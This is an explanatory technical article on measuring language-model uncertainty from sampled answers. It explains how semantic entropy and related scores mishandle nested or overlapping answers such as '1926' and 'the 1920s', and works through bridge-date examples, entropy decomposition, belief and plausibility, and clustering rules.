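# Measuring model uncertainty when candidate answers are nested or overlap

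## How sampled answers become an uncertainty score, and where nesting breaks it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible continuations. It produces a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not it learned the fact in training, and the wording seldom shows whether it did. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to give each answer a number that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Some methods use the token probabilities, some prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and a large family of methods samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ.

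*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example about a cancer drug to show why it helps to ask a model the same question repeatedly. When asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", the model names the right protein variant on some runs and a wrong one on others. Only the random seed has changed, so the model is guessing. The paper acknowledges that this method misses errors the model makes consistently. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it on every run, so its answers will agree perfectly even though they are wrong.

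Nested answers cause a different problem. "1926" and "the 1920s" differ in meaning, but both can be correct dates for the same bridge. Most scores count them as disagreeing.

### From ten answers to one number

The common procedure is to sample several answers, group them, and compute an uncertainty score. Farquhar and colleagues measured uncertainty from ten answers per question, drawn at temperature 1. This setting leaves the model's probabilities unscaled, so likely answers come up often and unlikely ones occasionally. To judge whether the model was right, they used a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1, which favours the most likely tokens. Ten has become the usual number of samples, according to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025).

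The next step is to group the sampled answers. The crudest rule groups identical strings. A better rule groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The entropy over the resulting groups is called semantic entropy.

The last step turns group sizes into a score. If the answers fall into k groups, and pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the Shannon entropy is

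H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

with natural logarithms throughout. Ten answers in one group give 0. Ten answers in ten groups give ln 10, about 2.303, the most that ten samples can reach. When a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can weight each group by the probability of its members instead of counting heads, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the counting version performs about as well, and it needs nothing except the text.

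Ten samples may miss meanings that the model produces only occasionally, which makes the computed entropy too low. McCabe and colleagues compared count-based entropies from small samples with an entropy based on 100 samples and token probabilities, and found that the small samples underestimated it on average. Under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, they calculate that ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever more than four exist. Nesting raises the score instead, because it puts answers that nobody would see as conflicting into separate groups. The two errors can cancel on a given question, but only by chance, because their causes are unrelated.

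### Three ways to judge a score

Uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers nearly always evaluate uncertainty scores by checking whether they are higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it.

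Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated system gives with 70% confidence should be right. An entropy of 0.673 is not a probability, so we have to convert it into one before we can assess calibration.

A score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking answers. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of 159 papers. Of these, 146 tested their scores against correctness, and 81 of the 146 reported only ranking measures. For most published scores, then, the evidence supports a claim about how they order answers but gives little guidance on how to interpret any single value.

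The practical use of the score is selective prediction, where the system answers only when its uncertainty is low enough and declines otherwise. To test the score, an evaluator sorts the questions by it, keeps the most confident 80%, say, and measures accuracy on those. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as the share of answered questions shrinks.

### Five relations between two answers

One statement entails another when the second must be true if the first is. "The bridge opened in 1926" entails "the bridge opened in the 1920s". The second does not entail the first, because the bridge could have opened in 1923.

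MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, offer a convenient picture. Treat each statement as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Entailment is then containment of one set in another, and two statements contradict each other when their sets share no situation. Their full inventory has seven relations, some of them finer than a comparison of answers needs. Five will do here:

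| Relation | Example | Label, first to second | Label, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | "1926" / "in the year 1926" | entailment | entailment |
| Nested | "1926" / "the 1920s" | entailment | neutral |
| Overlapping | "between 1924 and 1927" / "between 1926 and 1929" | neutral | neutral |
| Compatible but unrelated | "1926" / "on a Sunday" | neutral | neutral |
| Exclusive | "1926" / "1931" | contradiction | contradiction |

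The last two columns show what an ideal natural language inference (NLI) model would return. An NLI model takes a pair of texts and labels the step from the first to the second as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Most automatic comparison of answers relies on these labels, but MacCartney and Manning note that the three-way scheme puts reverse entailment in the same class as independence. The step from "the 1920s" to "1926" is labelled neutral, just like the step from "1926" to "on a Sunday", so the nesting can be detected only by testing in both directions.

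Even two tests can't distinguish the third row from the fourth, because in both rows the answers can be true together and neither entails the other. Two overlapping date ranges constrain the same quantity, so accepting both narrows the year of the opening to 1926 or 1927, but adding "on a Sunday" doesn't narrow the year.

All five relations hold relative to a question. The numeral "1926" becomes a claim, and so can entail other claims, only when it answers a question such as "When did the bridge open?" The question also determines which answers exclude each other. A bridge might have opened to trains in 1926 and to cars in 1931, so the two years exclude each other only once it is clear which opening is meant. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) therefore defines its relations relative to the question, so that two answers are compatible if at least one situation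 consistent with the question makes both true.

### Four sets of answers about a bridge

Suppose a model answers "When did the bridge open?" ten times, and the bridge opened only once. Here are four possible outcomes and the entropy of each when every distinct answer forms its own group.

| Set | Ten sampled answers | Entropy | Contradiction among the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 "the 1920s", 6 "1926" | 0.673 | No |
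| B | 4 "the 1920s", 3 "1926", 3 "1929" | 1.089 | Yes, 1926 against 1929 |
| C | 9 "the 1920s", 1 "1926" | 0.325 | No |
| D | 5 "1926", 5 "1931" | 0.693 | Yes, 1926 against 1931 |

For set A the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the sum is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.6 × 0.511 = 0.673. Every answer in A is true if the bridge opened in 1926, while at least half the answers in set D are false whatever the facts are, yet the two scores differ by only 0.020. A system that declines to answer above some threshold could treat A and D differently only if the threshold fell between those scores.

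Even that small difference depends on the group sizes in the example. Entropy depends only on group sizes, so a conflict with six answers of "1926" and four of "1931" scores 0.673, the same as A. If the conflict splits seven to three, it scores 0.611, which is lower than the harmless set A, so any threshold that flags the conflict also flags A. Grouping by meaning does not help either, because "1926" and "the 1920s" do not mean the same thing and stay in separate groups.

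Set C has the lowest score of the four, 0.325. All ten answers place the opening in the 1920s, but only one says 1926. The answer a user sees may be a separate draw. If that draw is "1926", the low score reflects agreement on the decade and gives almost no support for the year.

The ten answers in set B agree on the decade, but six of them disagree on the year. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate the same pattern with Einstein's birth date, where the sampled answers give different days and months but all imply 1879. Whether such a set shows a confident model or a confused one depends on how precise an answer the asker wanted. The conflict in B is real for someone who needs the year, but for someone who needs only the decade, its score of 1.089, the highest in the table, is a false alarm.

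### False alarms and missed conflicts

The bridge example is invented, but Farquhar and colleagues report a real case of this failure from their tests. When asked when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service, the model answered "1 October 1998". Two of the three resampled answers shown repeat that date, and the third gives only the year. The grouping step separated the date from the year, so the score flagged a likely fabrication, even though the reference answer was 1998. They attribute the error to overly sensitive grouping, and add that distinguishing the day from the year would have been right in some other context.

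Dong and colleagues tested eight models on four question-answering datasets and counted the questions for which at least one sampled answer entailed another without being entailed by it. Averaged across models, the share ranged from 64% on TriviaQA, a trivia collection, to 93% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Individual results ranged from 39% for one Llama 2 model on TriviaQA to 99% for a Falcon model on SQuAD. These figures probably overstate true nesting, because an NLI model judged all 45 pairs among the ten answers to each question, and one wrong label is enough to add a question to the count. Even if the true rates were much lower, nesting would still be common.

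There is also evidence that harmless variation in answers makes uncertainty scores less reliable in general. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses 539 questions written in matched versions, one with a single right answer and another that accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It tests 16 uncertainty scores on five models, measuring selective prediction on a scale where 1 matches a perfect ordering of the answers and 0 is no better than declining at random. All 16 scores did worse on the questions with several right answers. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and a score based on the model's own stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262.

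The drop occurs because the uncertainty score can be high even when every answer is right. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N valid answers, each has probability 1/N and the uncertainty is ln N. The two factions are not nested, so the experiment bears on nesting only by analogy, but in both cases the score rises with the variety of answers, whether or not any are wrong. In use, such a false alarm makes a system withhold a good answer, replace it with a vaguer one (back-off), or send it to a person for an unnecessary check (escalation).

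Merging answers whenever they are compatible puts sets A and C into one group each, with a score of 0, and leaves D at 0.693, but it fails on set B. "The 1920s" is compatible with both "1926" and "1929", but those two years exclude each other, so compatibility, unlike sameness of meaning, does not carry over from pair to pair. Grouping programs often save time by comparing each new answer with only the first member of an existing group. That shortcut is safe for sameness of meaning, but with compatibility it makes the score for B depend on the order of sampling. If "the 1920s" comes first, all ten answers join it and the entropy is 0, which indicates total confidence. If "1926" comes first, the decade answers join it, "1929" starts its own group, and the entropy is 0.611, which indicates substantial conflict.

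## Fixing the level of detail before measuring

The order of sampling can change the score for set B because some of its ten answers give the year of the opening ("1926" and "1929") while others give the decade ("the 1920s"). Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, to measure how uncertain we are about which of a set of possible events with known probabilities will occur. This assumes that exactly one of them will. Years meet that condition and so do decades, but a list that mixes the two does not, because a bridge that opens in 1926 also opens in the 1920s. We therefore have to choose a set of outcomes that don't overlap before we calculate entropy.

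*Towards the full information chain theory* (2012) fixes the level of detail by defining a question as a division of the possibilities into separate parts. A valid answer shifts probability between the parts without changing the relative probabilities inside any of them. "1926" is not a valid answer to "Which decade?" because it also settles the year. "The 1920s" is a valid answer to "Which year?" because it makes ten years more likely and all others less likely, although it leaves open which of the ten is correct.

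### Splitting entropy by level

Suppose for now that every sampled answer names a year. Let qᵢ be the share of answers that fall in decade i, and Hᵢ the entropy of the years within that decade, ignoring all other decades. A year with a share r of its decade has an overall share of qᵢr, and ln(qᵢr) = ln qᵢ + ln r. Summing over all the years separates the two logarithms:

H(year) = H(decade) + q₁H₁ + q₂H₂ + … + qₖHₖ

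The entropy over years equals the entropy over decades plus the expected entropy of the year once the decade is known. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls this grouping rule the chain rule and ranks it as the most important algebraic property of Shannon entropy. Shannon started from the requirement that breaking one choice into two successive choices must leave the total entropy the same, with the entropy of the second choice weighted by how often that choice arises. He proved that only his formula, apart from the choice of unit, satisfies this requirement and two milder ones.

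For a model split evenly between 1926 and 1929, the decade contributes 0 to the entropy and the year within the decade contributes 0.693. Set D, split evenly between 1926 and 1931, has the same total, but all of it comes from the decade. With five answers of "1926", three of "1929" and two of "1931", the decade contributes 0.50 and the year within the decade contributes 0.53, for a total of 1.03.

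Neither part can be negative, so moving to a coarser level never raises the entropy. *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference* (Miller, 2026) derives this as a special case of a broader inequality. Anyone who picks the level after seeing the scores can therefore make a model look as certain as they like by choosing a coarse enough level. For example, all four bridge sets score 0 if the question asks only for the century.

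The level of detail also determines which answers count as wrong. Ellinger and Groh asked models for the birth and death dates of well-known people, then replaced every date more precise than a year with its year. This raised the accuracy of the small model Ministral 3 3B from 38.36% to 74.53% on the same answers. A hallucination detector tested on those two sets of labels would face two very different tasks.

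Coarsening a date takes no outside facts, since "14 March 1879" already implies March 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. But Ellinger and Groh had to consult Wikidata, a public database, to turn a city into a country, and they acknowledge that this assumes the model also knows which country the city is in. Conversely, no rule turns "the 1920s" into a specific year. Some agreement statistics spread the answer evenly over the ten years, which gives weight to years that no sample mentioned.

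### Why the decade is always the safer answer

The probability that the bridge opened in the 1920s is the probability that it opened in 1926 plus the probability that it opened in one of the other nine years, so the decade is at least as probable as the year. The same holds at each step from "1 May 1926" to "1926", "the 1920s" and "the twentieth century". In general, if one answer entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first.

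A more specific answer carries more information but is less likely to be correct. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (Saz and Fekri, 2026) uses a measure from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that defines a statement's content as one minus its probability. Take two yes-or-no facts, with all four combinations equally likely. Asserting both facts rules out three combinations and has a content of 0.75, while asserting only one rules out two and has a content of 0.5. Choosing how specific to be means trading the chance of being correct against content, which requires judging how much each level of detail is worth to the user.

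The shares in set A break the probability rule if we read them as probabilities. "The 1920s" has a share of 0.4 and "1926" a share of 0.6, but a decade cannot be less likely than one of its own years. The entropy of 0.673 measures how hard it is to predict which answer the model will write next, not uncertainty about the bridge.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) draw this distinction in general terms, separating the probability that a model generates an answer from the model's confidence that the answer is correct. They call the assumption that the two match "sampling faithfulness", and most sampling methods implicitly rely on it. Their definitions also require that exactly one class of answers be correct in any possible situation. Nested answers violate this requirement regardless of the model.

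Matta and colleagues then tested whether confidence is consistent with entailment, using questions that take two steps. To say where a bridge's designer was born, for example, one must first identify the designer. Supplying the designer's name leaves only the second step, so confidence should not fall. They drew 16 answers to each version and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. It fell on 31% of the questions. Some of these drops must be due to chance differences between two small samples, and the test compares two questions rather than two levels of detail for one date. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking for the year and the decade separately and expecting the two confidences to be consistent. Counting entailments within one set of samples avoids the problem, because every answer that entails "1926" also entails "the 1920s".

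### Coarse answers as sets of years

In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory for evidence that supports a set of possibilities but doesn't show which one is true. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the theory to models that take images as well as text. The theory suits nested answers because it lets an answer cover more than one outcome.

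Each answer corresponds to the set of years that would make it true, and the share of samples giving that answer is the set's "mass". In set A, the year 1926 has a mass of 0.6, and the full set of years from 1920 to 1929 has a mass of 0.4, which is not divided among the individual years.

An answer's support (Shafer's term is "belief") is the total mass of all sets that lie entirely inside it, which is the share of samples that entail it. Its plausibility is the total mass of all sets that share at least one year with it, which is the share of samples compatible with it.

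| Set | "1926": support to plausibility | "The 1920s": support to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| B | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 to 1 |
| C | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| D | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 |

The gap between the two numbers is the share of answers too coarse to either support or rule out the candidate answer. In set B, three answers of "1929" rule out 1926 and lower its plausibility to 0.7. Set D has no gap because every answer names a year. Set C has the widest gap, although its entropy was the lowest of the four. These ranges reflect only the coarseness of the answers, not sampling error, so another ten samples could move both ends.

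### Conflict and non-specificity

Klir and Parviz (1992), in *A Note on the Measure of Discord*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in evidence of this form. Non-specificity comes from answers that leave many possibilities open, and conflict comes from answers that pull in different directions. If mᵢ is the share of samples that give answer i, and nᵢ is the number of years that answer leaves open, the non-specificity is

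N = m₁ log₂ n₁ + m₂ log₂ n₂ + … + mₖ log₂ nₖ

The base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits, and multiplying by 0.693 converts it to nats, the unit of the earlier entropies. An answer that names one year contributes nothing, since log₂ 1 = 0. A decade contributes its share times 3.32 bits (log₂ 10). Sets A and B each come to 0.4 × 3.32 = 1.33 bits, set C to 2.99 and set D to 0.

Those values depend on treating the year as the finest level. If days are the basic unit, "1926" covers 365 possibilities, and the non-specificity of D rises from 0 to 8.51 bits while that of A rises from 1.33 to 9.84. The difference between the two sets stays at 1.33 bits, so comparisons depend less on the choice of unit than absolute values do.

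Conflict is harder to define. Klir had earlier helped propose a measure called discord. For each answer, it takes the share of every other answer's possibilities that lie outside it, weights each share by that other answer's mass, and adds them up to get a degree of conflict c. Discord is the average of −log₂(1 − c) over all the samples. In set A, nine of the ten years in "the 1920s" lie outside "1926", so "1926" has a conflict of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the set has a discord of 0.39 bits.

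Klir and Parviz regard this as a conceptual defect. In their example, one report puts Joe's age between 15 and 17, and another describes him as a teenager. The first report entails the second, so the second cannot conflict with it, yet discord counts the ages 13, 14, 18 and 19 as disagreement.

Their replacement, strife, reverses the comparison by measuring the share of an answer's own possibilities that lie outside the other answers. "1926" lies wholly inside "the 1920s", so it now has no conflict. But nine-tenths of "the 1920s" lies outside "1926", and Klir and Parviz count that as conflict because the coarse claim doesn't imply the fine one.

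| Set | Non-specificity (bits) | Discord (bits) | Strife (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| B | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| C | 2.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both measures rank D above B, whereas plain entropy ranked B first. Strife is still above zero for set A, and slightly higher than discord, although all ten answers can be true together. One can count only answers that exclude each other by replacing 1 − c with the answer's plausibility, which gives 0 for A and C, 0.31 for B and 1 for D.

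### What a coarse sample reveals about the model

Strife makes sense if "the 1920s" means that the model has no preference among the ten years. A run that produces "1926" then conflicts with that answer at least slightly. But if the model would have produced "1926" under slightly different phrasing, the two answers don't conflict. The right measure of conflict therefore depends on whether a coarse answer reflects missing knowledge or only a choice of wording.

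The argument that a vague answer reflects missing knowledge starts from how people behave. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, describe people answering from memory as balancing being correct against being informative. In an earlier model, people gave the most precise answer that passed a minimum level of confidence, so a vague answer was a sign of doubt. Ackerman and Goldsmith added a minimum level of informativeness, because social expectations also matter. So even for people, the level of detail in an answer is an imperfect guide to what they know.

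For language models, the evidence leans towards the prompt's wording as the reason an answer lacks detail. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) had models fill in the blank in sentences such as "Toronto is located in …", where both "Ontario" and "Canada" are true. The models of that period only slightly preferred the more specific word. Changing the prompt made them more specific without further training, so they already had the detail but the original prompt didn't bring it out.

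*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) scores the coarseness of questions and answers on a scale from 0 to 100, across 16,689 questions. Questions averaged 70.1 and answers 69.6 when models were right, compared with 65.4 and 66.0 when they were wrong. Ellinger and colleagues conclude that, when wrong, models often answer at the level of detail the question implies instead of one their confidence supports. The question and answer scores are probably closer than they should be, because a full-sentence answer tends to repeat words from the question.

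Training can change this. Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned four models on answers at the finest level that each model's own samples or recognition tests supported, and all four then gave coarser answers more often where the original model had been less confident. A coarse answer from a model trained this way is some evidence of ignorance, whereas one from an ordinary model is weak evidence either way.

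### Asking again at a fixed level

A practical test is to repeat the question with the level of detail fixed: "In which year did the bridge open? Give a year." If the four coarse answers in set A differed from the rest only in wording, all ten new answers should be "1926", with an entropy of 0. If the model could not supply the year on those runs, the four new answers might be four different wrong years, and the entropy of all ten would be 1.228. The original score of 0.673 matches neither case.

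Suppose the answers that already name a year stay the same and the rest fall somewhere in the 1920s. By the same reasoning, the entropy over years can range from 0.611 to 1.643 for B and from 0 to 2.303 for C, while D stays at 0.693. Set C is therefore compatible with anything from complete agreement to the greatest disagreement ten samples can show. Once every answer names one year, non-specificity is 0, support equals plausibility, and ordinary entropy applies.

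Re-asking doubles the number of samples, and it also invites guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. These answers are useless to the user, but they work well for measuring uncertainty because their disagreement is a clear sign of guessing. A system can compute its score from the forced answers and still show the user a coarser answer.

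Experiments on human memory show the same drawback. In *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism*, autistic and non-autistic witnesses first reported freely, then had to answer at fixed fine and coarse levels of detail. Their free reports were somewhat more accurate than the forced fine answers and much less accurate than the forced coarse ones. *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* (2005) tested people immediately, after a day or after a week, and found that accuracy declined more slowly when they could choose the level of detail than when they had to be precise.

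Asking for a different level of detail also changes the question's wording. When Matta and colleagues compared paraphrases of the same factual prompt, confidence based on agreement among samples differed by 0.163 on average. Part of any change after re-asking may therefore come from the new wording, so an evaluator should try several phrasings at the same level before concluding that the model did or didn't know the year.

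### One level or several

Insisting on one level of detail is most justified when the user needs that level. If a form has a field for the year, "the 1920s" is no more useful than a refusal. A fixed level also makes the possible answers to each question mutually exclusive and sets a clear standard of correctness.

The person who writes the prompt usually has to set the level of detail, because models seldom ask for clarification. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested a model, Qwen3.5-27B, on two kinds of vague query. Without special prompting, it asked for clarification on 1.6% and 2.0% of them. Two human annotators chose to ask on at least 96% of a sample of one kind and on all of a sample of the other, but they could see the complete query next to the vague one, which made it easy to spot what was missing. Telling the model to choose a suitable level doesn't help much. When Ellinger and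 Groh asked for the finest reliable answer, accuracy on dates rose by about one percentage point for two models and seven for another, and didn't change for the fourth.

The argument for accepting several levels of detail is that no single level suits every question. When Ellinger and Groh asked the model Gemma 4 31B when the film director David Lean died, all twenty samples implied April 1991, but no day appeared in as many as sixteen. The model's most common answer was 20 April, and the true date is 16 April. An evaluation that accepts only days marks this answer wrong, even though the month is right. Kalai and colleagues add that such grading encourages guessing, since "September 30" might earn a point and "Sometime in autumn" never can. The best fixed level also varies by model. On a score that rewarded both correctness and detail, the best level for dates was the century for the smallest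 of the four models and the year for the other three.

With the grouping rule, an evaluator can report a separate entropy for each level of detail. For set B, the entropy is 0 for the decade and between 0.611 and 1.643 for the year, and re-asking is needed to determine the exact value. For set D, it is 0.693 at both levels, so using the decade instead of the year would not reduce the uncertainty.

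## Clustering answers by meaning

Splitting entropy by level requires every answer to name a year or a decade in a standard form. Language models write ordinary text, so "1926", "in the year 1926" and "It opened to traffic in 1926" have to count as the same answer before anyone can calculate each answer's share. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues revised it a year later.

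### The algorithm step by step

1. Sample several answers to the question from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Take each remaining answer in turn and compare it with the first member of each existing group. An NLI model checks whether the old answer entails the new one and whether the new one entails the old. If both checks return "entailment", the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts another.
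4. Work out the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues put the question before both answers when comparing them, because an answer like "Paris" makes a claim only in response to a question. Their NLI model, DeBERTa-large, is much smaller than most of the models that generate the answers, so the checks take little compute. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes at most 90 checks. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each cluster usually avoids many of these checks. For example, ten answers with the same meaning need only 18.

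The last step has two versions. The first multiplies an answer's token probabilities to get the answer's probability. Longer answers get smaller products, so Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, a correction that they say has little theoretical justification. They then add up the results within each group and rescale the group totals to sum to 1. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three stay separate and 0.33 if the first two are merged.

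The other version uses the share of samples in each group, as in the bridge examples. The choice matters little in practice. McCabe and colleagues computed the group probabilities both ways for five models and four datasets. They compared the results using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two versions assign to any set of groups. The average distance never exceeded 0.053.

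A change to the entropy formula had a larger effect. The 2023 paper averages −ln p over the groups, so a group with one answer counts as much as a group with nine. For the shares in set C (nine "the 1920s", one "1926"), that formula gives 1.204 instead of 0.325, and 1.204 is well above the 0.693 for the evenly split conflict in set D. In a blog post about the later paper, Farquhar and colleagues report much better results after weighting each term by its probability.

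In the open-source toolkit LM-Polygraph, *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* has an option that averages over samples rather than groups. When each group's probability is estimated by counting its samples, this option gives the ordinary entropy over groups. Two programs can therefore give different "semantic entropies" for the same ten answers, even when they agree on the groups.

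### Early results

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models, with versions of up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA, where the model answers questions about a paragraph in its prompt. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Entropy without grouping, corrected for answer length, had 0.80 and 0.75. Counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66.

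The advantage of grouping was larger in the 2024 tests, which combined six models with five datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for prompting the model to judge whether its own answer is true. Part of the improvement over 2023 may come from code fixes, since according to the blog post, token-handling bugs had made the earlier results much worse.

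Kuhn and colleagues also checked the grouping by hand on 300 samples from each dataset. The entailment test agreed with a human label of "same meaning" or "different meaning" 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. If the TriviaQA figure applied to every pair, about three of the 45 pairs among ten answers would be mislabeled. Accuracy fell to 61% on CoQA when the sampling temperature rose to 1.5, because many of the answers were nonsense.

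### How the two-way test treats nested answers

The test requires entailment in both directions, so it puts "1926" and "the 1920s" in separate groups even if the NLI model makes no mistakes. All four bridge sets have the same scores as when every distinct answer formed its own group.

More levels of detail make the problem worse. Suppose the ten answers are three "1 May 1926", three "May 1926", two "1926" and two "the 1920s". All ten are true if the bridge opened on 1 May 1926, yet the two-way test splits them into four groups, with an entropy of 1.366. That is nearly twice the entropy of set D, where at least half the answers must be false.

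The two-way test, which McCabe and colleagues call "strict entailment", can reasonably be defended. A year and a decade differ in meaning, and the difference matters to someone who needs the year. There is also only one way to group answers by identical meaning, so with a perfect NLI model the order of the samples cannot affect the score.

The test can also merge answers that should stay separate. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Their system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as having the same meaning, although only "brain" is specific enough to be a good answer. The pair is close to nested, since the brain is part of the central nervous system. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking real examples before using the method in a product.

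### Merging answers when one entails the other

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They adopted this rule, which they call a "non-defeating" check, because DeBERTa missed more entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did.

The experiment tested biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the system computed the entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. The rule therefore compares short texts rather than whole biographies.

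The main tests on sentence-length answers used the two-way rule, with GPT-3.5 judging entailment. The false alarm about BSkyB came from those tests and is consistent with that rule. The looser rule would have merged "1 October 1998" with "1998", because the first entails the second and the two don't conflict, and this would have removed the alarm. The paper's methods section describes the looser rule only for the biographies, though the blog post less precisely links it to "longer generations" in general.

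The looser rule fixes set A by putting "1926" and "the 1920s" in one group, which gives an entropy of 0. On set B, the entropy is 0 if "the 1920s" comes first and 0.611 if either year does, the same as when merging all compatible answers.

If the answers are in random order, "the 1920s" comes first 40% of the time. Two runs that produce the same ten answers can therefore receive either the lowest possible score or one close to that of an outright conflict, depending on the order.

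Merging can also hide a lack of support for the details. Suppose a biography gives someone's date of birth as 12 March 1950 and the three new answers give only "1950". The looser rule groups all four, so the entropy is 0, although none of the new answers gives the day or month. The two-way rule gives an entropy of 0.562. The looser rule also lowers Set C's score from 0.325 to 0, even though only one answer in ten supports "1926".

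### Why the order changes the score

Like compatibility, the looser rule is not transitive. It is narrower than compatibility because it keeps overlapping ranges such as "between 1924 and 1927" and "between 1926 and 1929" separate, but that does not help with set B, where each year entails the decade but the two years contradict each other.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that even their two-way test is not strictly transitive in practice, because the NLI model makes errors and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. The groups can then depend on the order of comparison, although the researchers noticed no problem when they inspected the output. A better NLI model would reduce that dependence but would not fix the looser rule, which gives two different scores for set B even when every label is right.

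The program could also add an answer to a group only if it passes the test against every member. Or it could link any two answers that pass and treat all answers connected by a chain of links as one group. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.num_sem_sets* counts groups by following such chains.

| Rule for joining a group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.673 | 1.089 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
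| Looser rule, first member only | 0 | 0 or 0.611 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Looser rule, every member | 0 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Looser rule, chains of links | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Following chains removes the effect of order, but it always connects "1926" to "1929" through "the 1920s", so it never detects the conflict in B. Checking every member always detects the conflict, but the score is stable in B only because the two years have equal shares. With four "the 1920s", five "1926" and one "1929", the entropy is 0.325 if the decade answers join "1926" and 0.693 if they join "1929". Nothing in the answers determines which year the decade answers support, so any rule that puts each answer in exactly one group has to place them arbitrarily.

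### Separating the comparison from the formula

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) divides methods of this kind into two components, a comparison operator and an aggregator. The comparison operator determines how two answers are related, and running it on all pairs of N answers fills an N × N table S. The aggregator F turns this table into a single uncertainty score, U = F(S).

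In semantic entropy, the operator is the two-way entailment test, and the aggregator is the grouping procedure together with the entropy formula. The count-based and token-probability versions differ only in the aggregator.

This division helps locate the faults in the bridge examples. The two-way operator records 0 both for "1926" and "the 1920s" and for "1926" and "1931". Set A and a six-to-four split between two exclusive years therefore produce the same table, and no aggregator that uses only that table can distinguish them. The score for set B changes because the grouping procedure depends on the order of the answers, even though the looser operator gives each pair the same value in any order.

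Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have put most of their effort into aggregators while borrowing operators from other tasks. They tested the borrowed operators on pairs of answers to real questions:

| Operator | Pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Shortest and longest correct answer to a question | 0.29 |
| NLI model | Correct sentence and the short reference answer | 0.27 |
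| External sentence encoder | Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | 0.91 |
| Internal states of a language model | Right and wrong answers that end in the same words | 0.87 |

A sentence encoder turns a text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. General-purpose encoders are highly sensitive to topic and wording. If two answers are identical except that one credits *The Origin of Species* to Charles Darwin and the other to Alfred Wallace, the encoder places their vectors close together.

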